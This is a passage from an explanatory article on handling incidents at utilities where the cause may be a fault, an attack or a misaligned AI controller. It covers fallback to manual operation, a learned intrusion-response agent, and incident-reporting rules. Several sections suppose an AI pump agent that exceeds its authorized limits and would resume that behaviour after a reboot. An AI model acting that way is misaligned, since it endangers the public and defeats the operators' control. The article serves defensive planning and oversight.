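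Human approval is only as reliable as the information the operator sees. An operator who sees a forged level of 2.4 meters will approve a command to keep pumping. Operators may also reject good decisions, as some at Yokkaichi considered doing. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and against what they can see, hear and feel, which would help with both problems.

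Under the guidance, operators should also prepare for two kinds of incident: malicious activity against an AI system and failure of the system. A misaligned agent fits neither very well, because no outsider has interfered with it and it may be working exactly as its training shaped it to. A utility could treat misalignment as a failure, but staff following a plan written for failures may just restart the agent, which would leave its goals unchanged.

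Some of the agencies' advice would make a later investigation easier. They want operators to log the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions, and to give the AI its own identity in those logs, separate from human users and ordinary machines. If the pump agent shared an operator's account, investigators could not tell from the log whether the agent, the operator or someone who had stolen the login had switched the pump on.

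The agencies also want AI vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. That would let the second town act on what happened in the first. But it works only if the vendor hears about the flood and the second town has negotiated a contract that requires the warning, which it may not have done.

### Running a plant by hand

Traditional automation is a good fallback if only the AI is suspect. If an intruder may be in the control network, the PLCs and operator screens are suspect too, and the utility may have to run the plant by hand, which is much more demanding.

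Few industrial security practitioners are sure that their plants could run by hand for long. SANS asked 696 of them whether their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15 percent said they were fully capable, 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent did not know.

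Two days is a reasonable test. After the 2015 attack, the Ukrainian power companies worked manually for months.

Security executives were much more confident. In a separate survey, SANS asked them what would happen to production if an attacker fully compromised their company's office computers. All who answered expected production to continue, 62 percent of them temporarily on manual controls and 38 percent indefinitely on isolated control systems. The questions differ, so the two surveys don't directly contradict each other. SANS doesn't say how many executives responded.

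There are reasons to side with the practitioners. They are closer to the work, and the executives' confidence rests on little testing, since only 14 percent of executives reported routine technical checks such as searching control systems for intruders. The executives also said that only 58 percent of their incident drills required the participation of plant managers and frontline operators, who would run the plant by hand.

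All of these figures are self-assessments, and several of the survey's seven sponsors sell tools that monitor industrial networks. Hinton adds that another company found that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. The 15 percent figure could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, since some of the 40 percent who did not know may work at plants that would manage.

AI could make manual operation harder over time. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Many plants already depend on very few people, and 68 percent of practitioners told SANS that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Operators at Yokkaichi set the valves by hand until the AI took over, but in ten years a plant like that may have nobody left who has done it.

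### A program that decides when to reboot

Some researchers want to automate the response. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a software agent to defend a replica of a small industrial network with two water tanks, a PLC for each, and three computers for supervising them. The attacker starts in the company's office network and tries to tamper with the tanks.

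Every 30 seconds, the defending agent receives six counts of network traffic. It can then do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the tanks' control processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine, replaces its passwords and changes its network address, but it can also interrupt operations for a while.

The agent learns by trying to keep a total cost low. The cost in period $t$ is

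$$C_t = \sum_{h} \sigma_h(S_t^h) + \sum_{p} \sigma_p(S_t^p) + \sigma_d(D_t)$$

The first sum penalizes the attacker's progress on each computer $h$, the second penalizes tampering with each tank process $p$, and the last term penalizes the agent's own action. A tampered tank adds a penalty of 10 in every period. A computer adds 1.5 once the attacker has broken into it and 3.5 once the attacker has learned from it how to control the tanks. Resetting a computer adds 2, resetting a tank's process adds 3, and resetting everything adds 12.

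Under these numbers, a needless reset carries a much smaller penalty than a missed attack. Resetting a tank by rebooting its controls adds 3, while leaving a tampered tank alone for five minutes adds 100. The study's comparison strategy is a simple rule that resets a tank when its expected penalty exceeds a threshold based on the penalty for a reset. If that threshold is 3, the rule resets the tank as soon as the estimated chance of tampering exceeds 30 percent.

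The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them with each new set of traffic counts. Le and Stadler trained it in a simulation and then tested it on the replica against three kinds of attacker. One headed straight for the tanks, one explored first, and one avoided machines the agent had recently reset. The agent did nearly as well as an idealized defender that could see everything the attacker did. In the simulation, it also beat the simple rule every time.

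The result is less impressive than it sounds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, notes that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real utility would not have. Le and Stadler also did not test other networks or types of attack. They acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, which limits what a defender may do. Rebooting the controls of a water tank is probably harmless, but interrupting a chemical reactor can be dangerous, so the penalty for doing so should be much higher than 3.

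For an operator who doesn't know the cause, the more serious gap is that the model leaves out accidental faults: each tank is either working normally or corrupted by the attacker. The agent also sees only network traffic, not water levels, so it would probably miss a jammed float. If a broken device or a hurried repair produced unusual traffic, the agent could only interpret it as normal variation or an attack, and might reboot a machine that engineers were trying to fix.

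Resetting passwords and rebooting would not fix a misaligned AI controller, which would resume the same behavior with its new passwords. If malware existed only in a device's working memory, as Triton did, the reboot could also erase the evidence before anyone knew there had been an attack.

### Making the process safe first

There is a good argument that operators should worry much less about the cause in the first hours. The safety switch cuts the pump's power when the water reaches 3.7 meters, whatever made the level rise, and it would be a worse switch if the cause had to be identified first. The RAND players' no-regret responses and the agencies' advice on fallback are based on the same idea.

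The time an investigation takes also supports this view. Investigators needed more than three months to confirm the attack on the smaller Polish plant, and no customer would have accepted three months without heat. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, in November 2026, makes the related argument that operational resilience should become a central objective of US policy on AI security. The group published it after roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Unlike better attribution alone, money spent on fallback controls and trained operators helps keep the water running whether the problem is a fault, an attack or misaligned AI.

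I'd think this settles the order of work for simple hazards.

The safe action sometimes depends on the cause. In Kyiv in 2016, restoring power could have damaged equipment if the attackers had managed to disable the protective relays. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers had compromised the safety system itself, so staff could not count on it to bring the plant to a safe state.

In many services, stopping is also safe only for a while. With the pump off, the tank can't overflow, but the town will run out of water during a hot weekend. Someone then has to decide what will run the pump, which depends on whether the PLC and the level reading can be trusted.

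For that decision, the staff need to know whether the reading is true and whether someone can still interfere with the equipment, but not who that person is or what the AI agent intended. They can check the reading in minutes against a gauge outside the control loop. Deciding whether the agent was misaligned or made a mistake can wait until investigators have its records, provided that the agent has no control over the pump in the meantime and nobody deletes the records.

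### Reporting before the cause is known

Legal reporting deadlines can fall long before operators know what caused an incident, and some reporting duties depend on the cause. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will require operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed the legal deadline for writing the detailed rule. It sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, with the scope still open, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still awaiting review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

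Power companies already have duties under the standards of NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid. One standard covers cyber incidents, and another covers events such as large losses of power. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive covers operators of essential services, and Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems.

| Rule | Does it depend on a malicious cause? | Main deadlines |
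|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Largely, since it covers events that jeopardize a system "without lawful authority" | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| NERC's cyber incident standard (CIP-008) | Partly, since it covers malicious acts and suspicious events | One hour after the company determines that the incident is reportable, or the end of the next day for an attempt |
| NERC's event reporting standard (EOP-004) | Not for most events | About one day |
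| NIS2, Article 23 | No | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for most other serious incidents |

The NERC standards are in force. EU countries had until October 2024 to turn NIS2 into national law, and many were late. Article 73 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Under that proposal, the rules would apply to systems used in infrastructure by December 2027 at the latest.

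A rule that depends on a malicious cause can fail when staff get the cause wrong. CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period begins when the operator reasonably believes a covered incident has happened. An operator who blames a contractor or a worn pump doesn't believe that, so the period never begins. It is also unclear how "without lawful authority" would apply to a utility's own AI agent that exceeds its limits, because the utility authorized the agent to run the pump.

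NIS2 handles uncertainty better because operators must report a significant incident whether or not they suspect a malicious act. The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether they suspect one. An incident is significant if, for example, it causes or could cause severe disruption. No customer of the smaller Polish plant lost heat, so a similar stoppage might fall below that threshold if staff took it for a maintenance error.

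One incident can also fall under several rules. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a US utility may owe reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Staff might have to tell one agency about a suspicious event while telling another that they had not yet identified an attack, and both reports could be accurate.

Article 73 comes closest to covering a harmful decision by an AI controller, because it applies to malfunctions as well as other incidents. But it would cover the pump agent only if the agent counts as high-risk, which for a water supply means that it serves as a safety component. The duty to report also falls mainly on the AI system's provider, and only once the provider has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider,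 Article 73 may require the provider to report only violations of fundamental rights.

The article bars a provider from altering the AI system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause, until it has informed the authorities. But this restriction applies to the provider, so a utility that restarted the agent to get its pump running could still erase evidence of the cause.
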